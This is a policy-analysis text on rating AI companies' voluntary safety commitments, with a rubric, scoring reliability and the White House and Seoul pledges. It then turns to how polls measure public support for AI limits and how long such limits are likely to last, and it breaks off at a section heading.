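The evidence is usually incomplete when a verdict is due. Suppose the company from the earlier example, which promised to have an outside laboratory test every new model before release, released ten models this year. The laboratory's dated reports cover eight of them. The company admits that it released the ninth without a test, and its contract bars the laboratory from discussing the tenth. A journalist could truthfully report either that the laboratory tested at least 80 percent of the models or that the company broke its promise.

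A monitor can deal with such cases by using five grades.

| Grade | What the evidence must show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | The party did everything it promised | The laboratory's reports cover all ten models |
| Partly kept | The party did some parts that the rubric lists separately, but not others | The laboratory tested all ten, but finished two tests after release |
| Broken | The party failed to do something essential | The company released a model with no test |
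| Withdrawn | The party publicly ended or weakened the promise before the claim fell due | In March the company announced that it would test only its largest models |
| Cannot be determined | The evidence supports none of the other grades | The laboratory may not say which models it tested |

The company in the example broke its promise, because it promised to test every model and skipped the ninth. If it had tested the ninth, the verdict would depend on the tenth, and the right grade would be "cannot be determined".

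"Withdrawn" should be a separate grade because merging it with any other would give companies a bad incentive. If withdrawals counted as broken promises, a company that announced a change would be graded no better than one that hid it. If monitors dropped withdrawn promises from the list, a company could avoid ever failing by cancelling each promise a week before its deadline. The grade should apply only to public withdrawals. Japan's council, for example, withdrew its 2030 robot targets in a published review, so anyone can date the change and read the reasons. When a promise disappears from a website without an announcement, the monitor should keep judging the company against the old text. A public withdrawal also does not erase earlier breaches.

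When some promises are rated "cannot be determined", it is better to publish the share a company kept as a range. If a company made N promises, of which K were kept and U cannot be determined, the share it kept lies between K/N and (K + U)/N. Counting the undetermined promises as broken would be unfair to a company that has good reason for secrecy, while counting them as kept would reward secrecy.

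However, this grade does not apply to every promise. If a company promised to publish something by a certain date and nobody can find it, the company has broken its promise.

### Writing the rubric first

A rubric lists the questions scorers will answer and the evidence each answer needs. Someone who writes it after seeing the results may choose questions that favour a particular company, even without meaning to.

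A change in weighting alone can change which company ranks first. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) uses 65 criteria to score the documents in which 12 companies describe how they manage severe risks. It gives equal weight to risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance. Anthropic came first with 34 percent and OpenAI second with 33. If governance had counted half as much as each of the other areas, OpenAI would have led by 33 percent to 32. Both weightings are defensible, so scorers have to choose one before they know which company it favours.

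A rubric for a new promise could take shape in five steps:

1. Copy the promise's exact wording, with its date and version.
2. Divide it into questions with a yes or no answer.
3. For each question, write down what evidence would justify a yes, what would justify a no, and what to do if there is none.
4. Fix the weights, the closing date for evidence and the treatment of late delivery.
5. Try the questions on a promise outside the study, correct the unclear ones, and publish the rubric before scoring begins.

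Any later change should appear in the final report with its reason and its effect on the scores.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) followed some of these steps. They divided the eight White House commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own words. Those words include a promise to "empower" trust and safety teams, which could mean many things, so the scorers worked out more specific criteria as disagreements came up. This is understandable in a first study, but it means they settled what would count after they had seen the companies' documents. A second edition could avoid this problem by starting with the published criteria.

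Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from an existing proposal based on industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and they intend to keep their method fixed. However, these criteria require more than the companies promised, so a low score shows that a document is weak by the standards of those industries but does not by itself show that a company broke its promise.

### Using two scorers

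Two members of Wang's team independently answered all 30 questions for each of 16 companies, giving a source and a quotation for each answer. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, or 75.6 percent. The whole team then discussed the other 117.

Some of that agreement would have occurred by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

κ = (p − e) / (1 − e)

Here p is the share of answers on which the scorers agreed, and e is the share expected by chance. About 53 percent of the final answers were yes. If each scorer also said yes about that often, they would agree by chance on 0.53² + 0.47², or about 50 percent, of the answers. Kappa would then be roughly (0.756 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.51, which is about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues call the scorers' agreement substantial, but it is modest for yes-or-no questions. They blame much of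 the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments.

The disputed answers make up 24 percent of the total, so how the team settled them could have changed the average score by up to 24 percentage points. Scorers should therefore record their answers before they talk to each other and publish both sets. A third person can decide the disputes without knowing who gave which answer. If the scorers disagree about what the promise means, the monitor should say so and give the result under each reading.

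In the study by Stelling and colleagues, one researcher scored three of the four areas, another scored governance, and two more reviewed all the scores. Reviewers can catch mistakes, but a reviewer who has already seen a score of 25 percent is more likely to find it reasonable. The team also published its reasoning for all 780 scores, which helps because critics can check any of them.

Two scorers from the same organisation may also share assumptions. For a disputed promise, it would be better to choose one scorer who tends to trust the company and one who doesn't.

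### The White House pledges of 2023

Fifteen companies signed the White House commitments in 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. Wang and colleagues scored all 16 using evidence available by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent.

Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, averaging 17 percent, and eleven scored zero. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9 percent, but only 17 fits the companies' individual scores.) They scored next lowest, averaging 34 percent, on encouraging outsiders to find and report flaws. No company met the criterion for helping citizens understand the technology, and only OpenAI and Anthropic met the criterion for sharing information with governments.

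In these scores, a "no" means that the scorers found too little public evidence from the company itself that it had kept the commitment. They did not use press reports or leaks, and only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish such evidence. A "no" can therefore mean either that the company broke the commitment or that the scorers could not tell, so the scores do not show how many promises the companies broke. If every "yes" is correct, the companies kept, on average, between 53 and 100 percent of what they promised.

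Missing evidence can still be informative, depending on whether the company would have wanted people to find it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the scorers initially think there is a 50 percent chance that a company pays outsiders for reporting flaws in its AI. The company has to advertise such a scheme for it to work, so a search would find it perhaps 90 percent of the time. After a search that finds nothing, the chance that the scheme exists is

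(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 9 percent.

Companies have good reason to keep quiet about how they protect model weights. If a search would find evidence of good protection only 30 percent of the time when it exists, finding nothing lowers the chance that a company protects its weights well from 50 to 41 percent. Both failures score zero in the study, but the first is much stronger evidence of a broken promise.

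A "yes" can also overstate what a company did. Companies scored an average of 92 percent for marking audio and images as AI-generated. But only 8 of the 16 made models that produce audio or images, and those 8 averaged about 84 percent. The other eight kept the promise without having to do anything. A rubric should record such cases as "not applicable" and leave them out of the average. The scorers also gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company did something else that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

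A high score also doesn't show that the pledge changed what a company did. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. They suggest that companies publish a report six months after signing on what they did for each commitment, especially anything they would not have done otherwise.

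### One Seoul record, many scores

The sixteen companies that made the Seoul commitments in May 2024 had to publish a safety framework by the AI summit in France the following February. Publication is easy to check, but the share of companies that kept the promise still depends on which companies and documents one counts.

The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that 12 of the 20 signatories had published policies. The March 2025 edition listed the same 12 companies, so no others joined them in the next nine months. The UK government had brought the number of signatories to 20 by adding organisations to the list on 7 February 2025.

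METR's undated list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, also has 12 frameworks. It names six signatories without one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The Future of Life Institute's more recent *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026. It found that Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, still had no published framework, and recommended that Mistral publish a full one. There is no sign of a thirteenth framework, although the index did not cover the other four companies that METR listed as having none.

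The table below scores the same record in several ways.

| Test | Original 16 signatories | All 20 signatories | The 12 that published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published a safety framework | 10 (63%) | 12 (60%) | 12 (100%) |
| Published a framework or, like IBM and Samsung, a related document | 12 (75%) | 14 (70%) | Not applicable |
| The framework has risk thresholds and conditions for halting both development and deployment | 6 (38%) | 6 (30%) | 6 (50%) |
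| The framework scores at least 50 percent with Stelling and colleagues | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third test comes from AGORA's copy of the Seoul text, in which the companies promised to stop if they cannot keep a model's risks below their thresholds. According to METR's December comparison, only the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft had all three elements.

A company spokesman could therefore say that 75 percent of the original signatories had published something relevant, and a critic could say that none had published a framework that scored at least half the available marks. The fairest figure for the promise to publish is 12 out of 20, with a note about IBM and Samsung. The content of the frameworks needs a separate figure, and 6 out of 20 is better because it measures the frameworks against what the companies promised. Stelling and colleagues' score is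 useful for comparing the frameworks with good practice elsewhere.

These figures don't show whether the companies were on time. xAI released its final framework in August 2025, about six months after the deadline, so METR's March count presumably relied on a draft. A monitor could grade the promise to publish as "partly kept" when a framework is late, provided the rubric set that rule beforehand.

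The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog non-profit, judged the original 16 companies on 19 February 2025, nine days after the deadline. It found that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment and six had. These can't be the same six as in the table, because the Midas Project put Meta among the ten that fell short. Its grades for follow-through ranged from an F, given to six companies, to Anthropic's B-. It also criticized the risk thresholds of all the companies as vague.

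### Documents and conduct

Stelling and colleagues gave companies' frameworks scores ranging from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A framework that combined the best existing answer to each criterion would score 51 percent, so an impossible standard cannot explain all the low scores. Much of the problem is wording such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", which lets a company do nothing and still comply.

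But a company can publish a good document without following it. xAI scored 75 percent for its commitment to publish risk assessments, which put it among the top three. Stelling and colleagues also report that it released Grok 4 without a model card, a document describing a model and its test results, although it had committed to share such results. The draft of xAI's framework had contained specific limits on dangerous capabilities, and Grok 4 exceeded those for cyberattacks. The final version, released a month after Grok 4, left the limits out. Because they appeared only in a draft, it would be too harsh to say that xAI broke a commitment by exceeding them, but someone who read only the final framework would not know that they had existed.

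Conversely, a company may act more carefully than its documents require. Stelling and colleagues gave Google DeepMind a score of 20 percent, just below Meta's 21, but the Future of Life Institute ranked DeepMind higher. The institute's seven reviewers also considered research, evaluations and survey answers, so the two rankings measure different things.

Survey evidence is weaker when companies do not respond. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that four of the nine companies did not answer: Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. The last three were the only companies with failing grades. They may well deserve those grades, but missing information could explain part of the difference, and a single letter does not show how much. Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that release their model weights and leave customers to add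 their own safeguards.

Readers also need to know who the scorers are. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and several members of its panel share its concerns. SaferAI, where Stelling and her colleagues did their study, had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Both facts are public, and neither makes the scores wrong, but a monitor should not score a document it helped write. It should also send each company a draft verdict and publish any reply alongside the final verdict.

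### When only the company knows the number

Some promises depend on figures that no outsider has. Suppose a company promises in 2027 to give a tenth of its computing power to safety research for the next four years. It has 100 units in the first year, and the total doubles every year, to 800 in the fourth.

A company might promise its safety researchers a tenth of its computing power for four years, during which its capacity doubles annually from 100 units to 800. If the promise means a tenth of the starting capacity, the researchers receive 10 units a year, or 40 in total. If it means a tenth of each year's capacity, they receive 10, 20, 40 and 80 units, or 150 in total. The company will have 1,500 units over the four years, so on the first reading it can keep its promise by giving safety research 2.7 percent of its computing power. It could also label ordinary product testing as safety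 research.

The evidence will probably be the company's own statement and perhaps former employees' accounts. If several former employees independently say that managers refused their requests for computing power, their accounts are a good reason to doubt the statement. They would not prove a breach in 2028, because the company could reply that it planned to provide most of the computing power in the final two years. Until an auditor sees the usage records, "cannot be determined" is the right grade. The company could avoid that grade by stating the yearly amount in chip-hours when it makes the promise.

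### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and presented it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks acceptable. In February 2026 it replaced the policy with version 3.0. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

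A serious argument for such a condition is that a competitor may build an equally dangerous model a few months later if one company stops while others continue, perhaps with weaker safeguards. The company that stopped would then have lost its influence over the technology without preventing the danger. But a company with a large lead can pause and still be ahead when it resumes.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers were not persuaded. They found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause, in some cases by adding conditions about competitors. They called this a "moving goalpost" that had undermined safety frameworks throughout the industry, and the institute advised Anthropic to reverse its change. Stelling and colleagues had already warned that companies that measure their risks against competitors' could lower their standards together. The same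 applies to pauses, because if every company pauses only when it is well ahead of all the others, at most one will pause at a time, and none will in a close race, however dangerous the models become.

A monitor should grade the original pledge "withdrawn" as of February 2026 and note that a weaker one replaced it. To judge separately whether Anthropic kept the pledge until then, the monitor would have to know whether any model in those 29 months needed safeguards that Anthropic didn't have. If none did, the pledge was never tested, and the monitor should say so rather than credit Anthropic with restraint.

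The scorer also has to state which version of a policy the verdict covers. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, four later than 3.0. METR's December comparison and Stelling and colleagues' study both used version 2.2, so Anthropic's place among the six companies in the Seoul table depends on a text that is no longer in force. If a scorer excluded Anthropic and also decided that the weakened pledges of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta no longer passed, only G42 and Microsoft would remain, or 10 percent of the 20 signatories.

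Anthropic's promise at Seoul is also hard to judge, because the Seoul text says that companies' approaches "may evolve" if they explain the changes publicly. Anthropic could argue that version 3.0 of its policy is such a change. A critic could answer that the clause lets a company change how it keeps risks below its thresholds, but doesn't let it train or release a model when it can't keep them there. The critic's reading seems closer to the text, which refers to approaches to meeting the agreed outcomes. Even so, weakening a written policy is different from building a forbidden model. A monitor could record now that Anthropic's policy no longer contains the unconditional promise made at Seoul, and call the promise broken only if there is evidence that the company trained or released a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds.

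## Measuring public consensus and what it can sustain

A company can withdraw a promise by publishing a new document, as Anthropic did with its pause pledge. An elected government can withdraw one by passing a new law, but it may lose votes if most people wanted the promise kept. People who favour limits on AI therefore often quote polls in which large majorities worry about the technology. Those majorities may not be enough to keep a limit in force for 20 years, because "consensus" can mean several things, some of which matter much more than others.

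| Meaning | How to measure it | How much it bears on survival |
|---|---|---|
| Majority opinion | The share of a representative sample that gives a particular answer | Little by itself |
| Agreement across parties | The same share among each party's supporters, and what the party leaders promise | A lot, because another party will eventually govern |
| Intensity | What people name, unprompted, as the most important issue, and whether they change their vote over it | A lot, because politicians mainly fear voters who act |
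| Expert consensus | A survey of a defined group of specialists | Some, if politicians and the public trust the experts |

Suppose 64 percent of voters favour a limit on AI. If that is 90 percent of one party's voters and 38 percent of the other's, the second party can please its own voters by promising repeal. If it is 64 percent in both parties, neither has an obvious reason to promise repeal. But ministers still have more to fear from the limit's opponents if those opponents would change their vote over the issue and its supporters wouldn't.

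Expert consensus might even divide Democrats and Republicans. A survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that AI is not a polarised issue among American adults, but that the two groups differ in how much they trust scientists to keep the public's interests in mind.

### Two-thirds say "too fast"

AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent thought AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly and 8 percent too slowly. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) gives the share who answered "about right" as 27 percent. The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points.

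Other pollsters get a similar majority. In February, 63 percent answered "too quickly" in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). Pew also offered "not sure", which 16 percent chose. Only 19 percent chose "about the right pace" and 2 percent "too slowly", so the extra option seems to have drawn people mainly from those two answers. The two-thirds who want AI to slow down therefore seem fairly sure of their view.

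The size of the gap between the parties is less certain. In the AP-NORC poll, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans said AI was developing too fast, a gap of 22 points. Less than four months earlier, YouGov (2026) found a gap of 5 points, with 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans saying so.

Between the two polls, Republican leaders publicly played down AI risks and opposed rushed regulation. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* reported in mid-September that President Trump had dismissed warnings about AI as a "sick conspiracy". House Speaker Mike Johnson said that rushing rules into law would lose the race to China. Some Republican voters may have adopted their leaders' views. However, the two pollsters used different samples and questions, and only interviewing the same people twice would show how many changed their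 minds.

Public opinion about AI can also shift within a year or two. Gallup (2026) found that Americans became less positive about AI in 2026 after two years of becoming more positive, with the sharpest change among young adults. The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them, poll finds* (2026) reports that 55 percent of respondents in a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from a year before. Yet on a question that Pew Research Center (2026) repeats every year, the share of people more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose only from 50 to 52 percent between June 2025 and June 2026. Anyone who tracks opinion over 20 years should therefore choose one question and keep using it.

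Finke finds public support for limiting AI plausible in the United States and Britain, but describes data from most countries as sparse. For China, the nearest figure measures trust in government, not views on the pace of AI. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) mentions a KPMG study in which confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI was 86 percent in China, 49 percent in the United States and 45 percent in Britain. Some Chinese respondents may have been reluctant to criticise their government to a pollster. Even sincere respondents could trust the government to regulate AI and also want it to build AI as fast as possible.

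### When slowing down has a price

Respondents can say AI development is moving "too fast" without considering any tradeoff. Some pollsters have instead offered a choice in which slower development has a drawback or faster development has a benefit.

In the Axios Harris poll of May 2025, 77 percent wanted companies to get AI right even if progress was slower, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025). The poll mentioned no drawback other than delay. When a question in another poll mentioned China, about 8 in 10 voters still preferred care to speed, Balara (2025) reports in *Fox News Poll*. A Politico poll of 2,064 adults in September 2026 produced much more divided answers, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) and Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*.

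| Poll | The choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Axios Harris, May 2025 | Get AI right even if that is slower, or advance fast despite errors | 77% to 23% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Develop AI carefully to manage risks, or advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |
| Politico, September 2026 | Pause AI development to reduce risk, or continue | 48% to 31%, with 22% unsure |
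| Politico, September 2026 | Whether it is acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries | Split |

The Fox and Politico polls asked different questions, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Fox presented staying ahead of China as an advantage of speed but didn't tell respondents that careful development would mean losing, a possibility Politico raised directly. Someone who wants the United States to be careful and also expects it to win could sincerely choose "careful" in the Fox poll and refuse to fall behind in Politico's.

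CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll of 2,051 adults, found that people wanted to slow AI but not stop it, and that most also thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. Many Americans seem to hold both views, which conflict if only America slows down but are easier to reconcile if China does too. These results are therefore better evidence of support for a mutual limit than for a unilateral one. A pollster could test this directly by asking about a limit that China has also accepted and that inspectors can check.

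In the Politico poll, 63 percent of respondents saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, but only 48 percent would pause development. People who voted for Trump in 2024 were almost evenly split, with 44 percent for a pause and 40 percent against, while Harris voters favored one by 58 percent to 28.

### From "too fast" to a 20-year limit

A poll finding that 64 percent of people think AI is developing too fast doesn't show that the same share would support a particular law. People who give that answer may be thinking of lost jobs, chatbots in schools or a data centre near their home. Some would like companies to slow down voluntarily. Very few have probably considered whether the law should ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.

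Support for a limit on AI development could shrink quickly with each added condition, as this example with invented shares shows. Of every 100 adults, 64 say AI is developing too fast. If three-quarters of them want a legal limit, 48 remain. If 70 percent of those would accept the particular limit the drafters chose, about 34 remain. If 70 percent of those would keep it for 20 years, even after an election or a recession, about 24 firm supporters remain. The real shares could be higher, but pollsters can find out only by asking about each condition.

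No poll today can measure the last of these shares well, because people are poor judges of what they will want in 2046 and the youngest voters in that year's elections will not be born until 2028. For the same reason, a series of ordinary majorities over time is better evidence of lasting support than one large majority at the start.

### Punishing politicians

Public opinion could protect a limit on AI development if politicians expected to lose votes by dropping it. Harbath reports in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* that 81 percent of American voters call it essential or important that the 2028 presidential candidates have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. But voters can call many issues important and still choose a candidate based on others, so this figure doesn't measure how many votes a politician would lose by dropping a limit.

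Election results are better evidence, and they are discouraging for promises to prevent disasters. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared American election results with government spending on natural disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparing for one, although each dollar spent on preparation saved an estimated 15 dollars or so of later damage. A government that keeps a commitment to restrain AI development would have the same problem, since it would need voters to reward it for preventing harm.

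Voters are more likely to punish a government for harms they can see. Leah Stokes found in *Electoral Backlash against Climate Policy* (2016) that the governing party in Ontario lost between 4 and 10 percentage points among people who lived within three kilometres of a proposed wind turbine. Data centres could have the same effect. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 49 percent of Americans oppose new ones in their area, including 31 percent who strongly oppose them. Public opposition may therefore threaten a target for building data centres sooner than it protects a commitment to restrain AI development.

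To punish a party for its handling of AI, voters also need an alternative they consider better. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither party to do a good job.

American policy since 2023 fits this picture. In a July 2023 poll for a think tank that favours caution, 72 percent of voters wanted to slow AI down and 8 percent wanted to speed it up, according to the Axios report. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw the result as a divergence between elite and popular opinion. More than three years later, the United States still has no federal limit on training frontier AI.

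### Cues from party leaders

Voters who haven't thought much about an issue often adopt their party's position. The best evidence comes from cases where a party suddenly reverses its position. In *How Political Parties Shape Public Opinion in the Real World* (2021), Rune Slothuus and Martin Bisgaard studied such reversals on welfare benefits in Denmark. They interviewed the same voters before and after, and found that the parties' supporters moved towards the new position by around 15 percentage points.

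Public opinion on AI looks open to cues from politicians. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at Annenberg, calls the lack of partisan division over AI striking and says that "the public is waiting to see what politicians will do". An early 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that more people in both parties expected AI to harm the creative arts than to help them, by 50 percent to 17 among Democrats and 36 to 26 among Republicans. The parties differed on government effectiveness. More Democrats expected AI to harm it than to improve it, by 37 percent to 17, while more Republicans expected improvement than harm, by 32 to 22. Where the two groups agreed, it may be partly because the parties had not yet made AI a test of loyalty.

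But cues have limits. About two weeks after Trump attacked the warnings, more than half of Republicans still told AP-NORC that AI was moving too fast. His comments may have persuaded some Republicans, but not most of them.

### The thermostat

Christopher Wlezien described the effect that is easiest to misread in *The Public as Thermostat* (1995). His idea is that when pollsters ask whether people want more or less of something, the answer depends on the gap between what people want and what they already have:

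R = P* − P

P* is the level of a policy that people would prefer, P is the current level, and R is their demand for more. When a government raises the current level, demand for more falls even if people's preferred level hasn't changed, just as a thermostat turns off the heating once the room is warm enough.

Wlezien tested this on American public spending and found the clearest effect for defence. In 1980 a majority of Americans thought the country spent too little on defence. By the mid-1980s, after President Reagan's large spending increases, only a small minority still thought so.

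The same could happen with AI. Suppose that, on an invented scale from 0 to 10, the typical voter wants AI to develop at a speed of 4, it is developing at 7, and a limit then slows it to 4. When pollsters repeat the AP-NORC question, far fewer people will answer "too fast" because the limit has given them what they wanted, but critics of the limit will say that the public has lost interest. A rise in "too fast" answers could also mislead. If AI speeds up from 7 to 9, more people will give that answer although their preferred speed is still 4.

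Once a limit exists, a monitor should therefore ask separately whether the government should keep, tighten, loosen or end it. People who no longer want new restrictions may still strongly oppose removing existing ones. Support for President Obama's health insurance law, for example, rose in 2017 when Republicans in Congress tried to repeal it.

### The Climate Change Act as a test

Britain's Climate Change Act is a good test of whether political agreement can last, because it began with unusually broad support. The environmental group Friends of the Earth campaigned for such a law from 2005, David Cameron's Conservatives backed the idea in opposition, and the Labour government introduced a bill. Only a handful of members of Parliament voted against it in 2008. In 2019 Theresa May's Conservative government tightened the Act's 2050 target to net zero emissions, and the House of Commons approved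 the change without a formal vote.

In October 2025 Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, promised to repeal the Act if her party won the next election. May publicly opposed the plan. The agreement between the two main parties had lasted 17 years, three years less than a 20-year limit on AI would require.

The public had not turned against climate policy to the same degree. In most years since 2019, roughly four in five people said in the government's survey that they were concerned about climate change. But that concern had become less intense. Fewer people named the environment as one of the country's most important problems than in 2021, while energy bills had become a major worry. Supporters of different parties also disagreed more about net zero than before. The Conservatives were losing voters to Reform UK, a party on their right that wants to abandon the net zero target, so they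 had more reason to listen to those voters than to the majority.

This suggests that a concerned majority cannot by itself stop a party from abandoning a commitment, especially if its rivals are competing for the minority that objects. However, voters have not yet had a chance to punish or reward the party for its pledge, since the next general election is not due until 2029. The Act is still in operation, and in June 2026, eight months after Badenoch's promise, Parliament voted the seventh carbon budget into law.

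An AI limit could be easier to keep in place than a climate law, because households notice expensive energy but might never notice the medicines or services that a more capable AI would have provided. It could also be harder, because a few very rich companies would notice exactly what the limit cost them and could spend heavily to end it.

### What "strong public buy-in" would mean

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, makes public support a condition for developing superintelligence. Its signatories, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, call for a ban on development that would not be lifted before there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in".

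The condition has a democratic rationale, since a few companies would be making a decision whose risks everyone would bear. But the Statement, which is only about 30 words long without its preamble, does not specify whose buy-in counts, how much of it is "strong", how long it must last or who would measure it. A company could therefore cite one favourable poll and claim that the condition was met.

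Polls are the cheapest way to measure buy-in, and pollsters can repeat them in many countries. The institute has already commissioned one, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which surveyed 2,000 American adults in the weeks before the Statement appeared. Because the institute campaigns for the ban, an independent body should run any poll whose result could end the ban.

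A rule that relies on a single poll would also be easy to exploit. Suppose the ban ends when 60 percent of people want to lift it, and true support is steady at 58 percent. With AP-NORC's margin of error, each poll has about a 9 percent chance of showing 60 percent or more. With monthly polls, the chance that at least one reaches 60 percent within a year is about two in three.

Requiring four consecutive results of at least 60 percent would reduce the chance of a lucky run from any given starting poll to less than one in 10,000. It would also delay some justified changes. If true support were 62 percent, the next four polls would all reach 60 percent only about 70 percent of the time. That delay seems acceptable if lifting the ban might be irreversible. These figures account only for sampling error, not for slanted questions or advertising campaigns by companies that want the ban lifted.

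**Citizens' assemblies** deal better with the problem that few people know much about superintelligence. Organisers choose perhaps 100 people by lot, adjusting the selection so that the group resembles the population. The members hear from experts with differing views, discuss the evidence over several weekends and vote on recommendations. House of Commons committees commissioned Climate Assembly UK, which worked this way in 2020 with 108 members.

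A citizens' assembly measures what people might think after studying a question, which is different from what the country thinks. In Ireland the two were close on abortion. In 2017, 64 percent of an assembly voted to allow it without restriction as to reasons, and the following year 66 percent of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban. But in March 2024 large majorities rejected two constitutional changes, on family and care, that grew out of a later assembly's work and had the support of the main parties. This may be partly because the government had altered the assembly's wording.

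An assembly of 100 people has a margin of error of about 10 points even if everyone invited takes part, and most people refuse. Whoever selects the experts can also influence the result. Assemblies are therefore more useful for deciding what to ask the public, and what people need to know before they answer, than for proving public support.

**Referendums** produce a clear result that politicians find hard to ignore. On the comparable question of nuclear power, Swiss voters approved a ten-year moratorium on new plants in 1990, with about 55 percent in favour. They refused to extend it in 2003, then in 2017 about 58 percent voted for an energy law that banned new plants again. Each vote was legitimate, but the changes in outcome show that one referendum does not settle a question for a generation.

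A referendum on superintelligence would also be national, so American voters could approve a project that puts Indians and Brazilians at risk. And a government that controls its country's media could produce buy-in, in a poll or a referendum, whenever it wanted to lift the ban.

A workable version of the condition could combine the three methods. The following wording is only an illustration.

A citizens' assembly in each member state reviews the survey question and a two-page account of the risks and benefits. An independent body then presents both to at least 2,000 adults in each state every six months. A state has public buy-in when at least 60 percent favour lifting the ban in four consecutive surveys. If a survey is late, the count of consecutive surveys starts again. Once there is public buy-in, each state whose constitution allows it holds a referendum.

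At six-month intervals, buy-in would take at least 18 months to establish, so a brief wave of enthusiasm after an impressive new product could not meet the condition. But the rule gives each member state a veto, which a government could use to keep the ban for reasons unrelated to safety. It also requires 60 percent public support to end the ban but sets no similar requirement for keeping it. If support for lifting the ban stayed at 55 percent for ten years, most people would be living under a ban they did not want, and politicians would have good reason to promise repeal.

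## Making a commitment last and deciding when it ends

A government can sincerely promise to limit AI and still want to break the promise ten years later, even if it has learned nothing new. Economists call this the time-inconsistency problem, in which the plan that looked best in advance no longer looks best when it is time to carry it out.

Suppose, for example, that each government counts gains and losses during its own term in full, and everything later at half value. Suppose also that lifting a limit on AI in 2037 would bring benefits worth 10 that year and damage worth 15 in 2042. For the government of 2027, both come after its term, so it counts them as 5 and 7.5 and plans to keep the limit. The government of 2037 uses the same figures and the same rule, but it compares an immediate benefit of 10 with later damage that it counts as 7.5, so it lifts the limit.

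In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described a related problem with threats. A government may say that it won't build flood defences for houses on a flood plain, but it will want to protect the houses once they are there, so people who foresee this will build anyway. Similarly, a government might threaten to shut down any model trained above its limit. Once hospitals and banks depended on such a model, shutting it down would hurt voters, so a company that expected leniency would have reason to train one. The threat is more believable if inspectors can stop the training run before anyone depends on the model.

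Later governments may also have good reasons to change or end a commitment. The danger may have passed, or the limit may no longer address it. A commitment therefore has to keep binding governments that merely find it inconvenient, but allow for its own end when it no longer serves its purpose.

### What the yearly risk adds up to

If a policy has the same chance r of repeal every year, its chance of surviving n years is (1 − r)ⁿ.

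| Yearly chance of repeal | Chance of surviving 10 years | Chance of surviving 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 82% |
| 2% | 82% | 67% |
| 5% | 60% | 36% |
| 10% | 35% | 12% |

A policy with a 5 percent risk of ending each year will probably be gone within 14 years. For a 90 percent chance of lasting 20 years, the yearly risk has to be about 0.5 percent.

The real risk is unlikely to be constant. If it were 10 percent in each of the first five years and 1 percent a year after that, the policy would have a 51 percent chance of lasting 20 years. If it survived the first five, it would have an 86 percent chance of lasting the other 15. In that case, its supporters should concentrate on the early years, especially the first change of government.

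### How long policies really last

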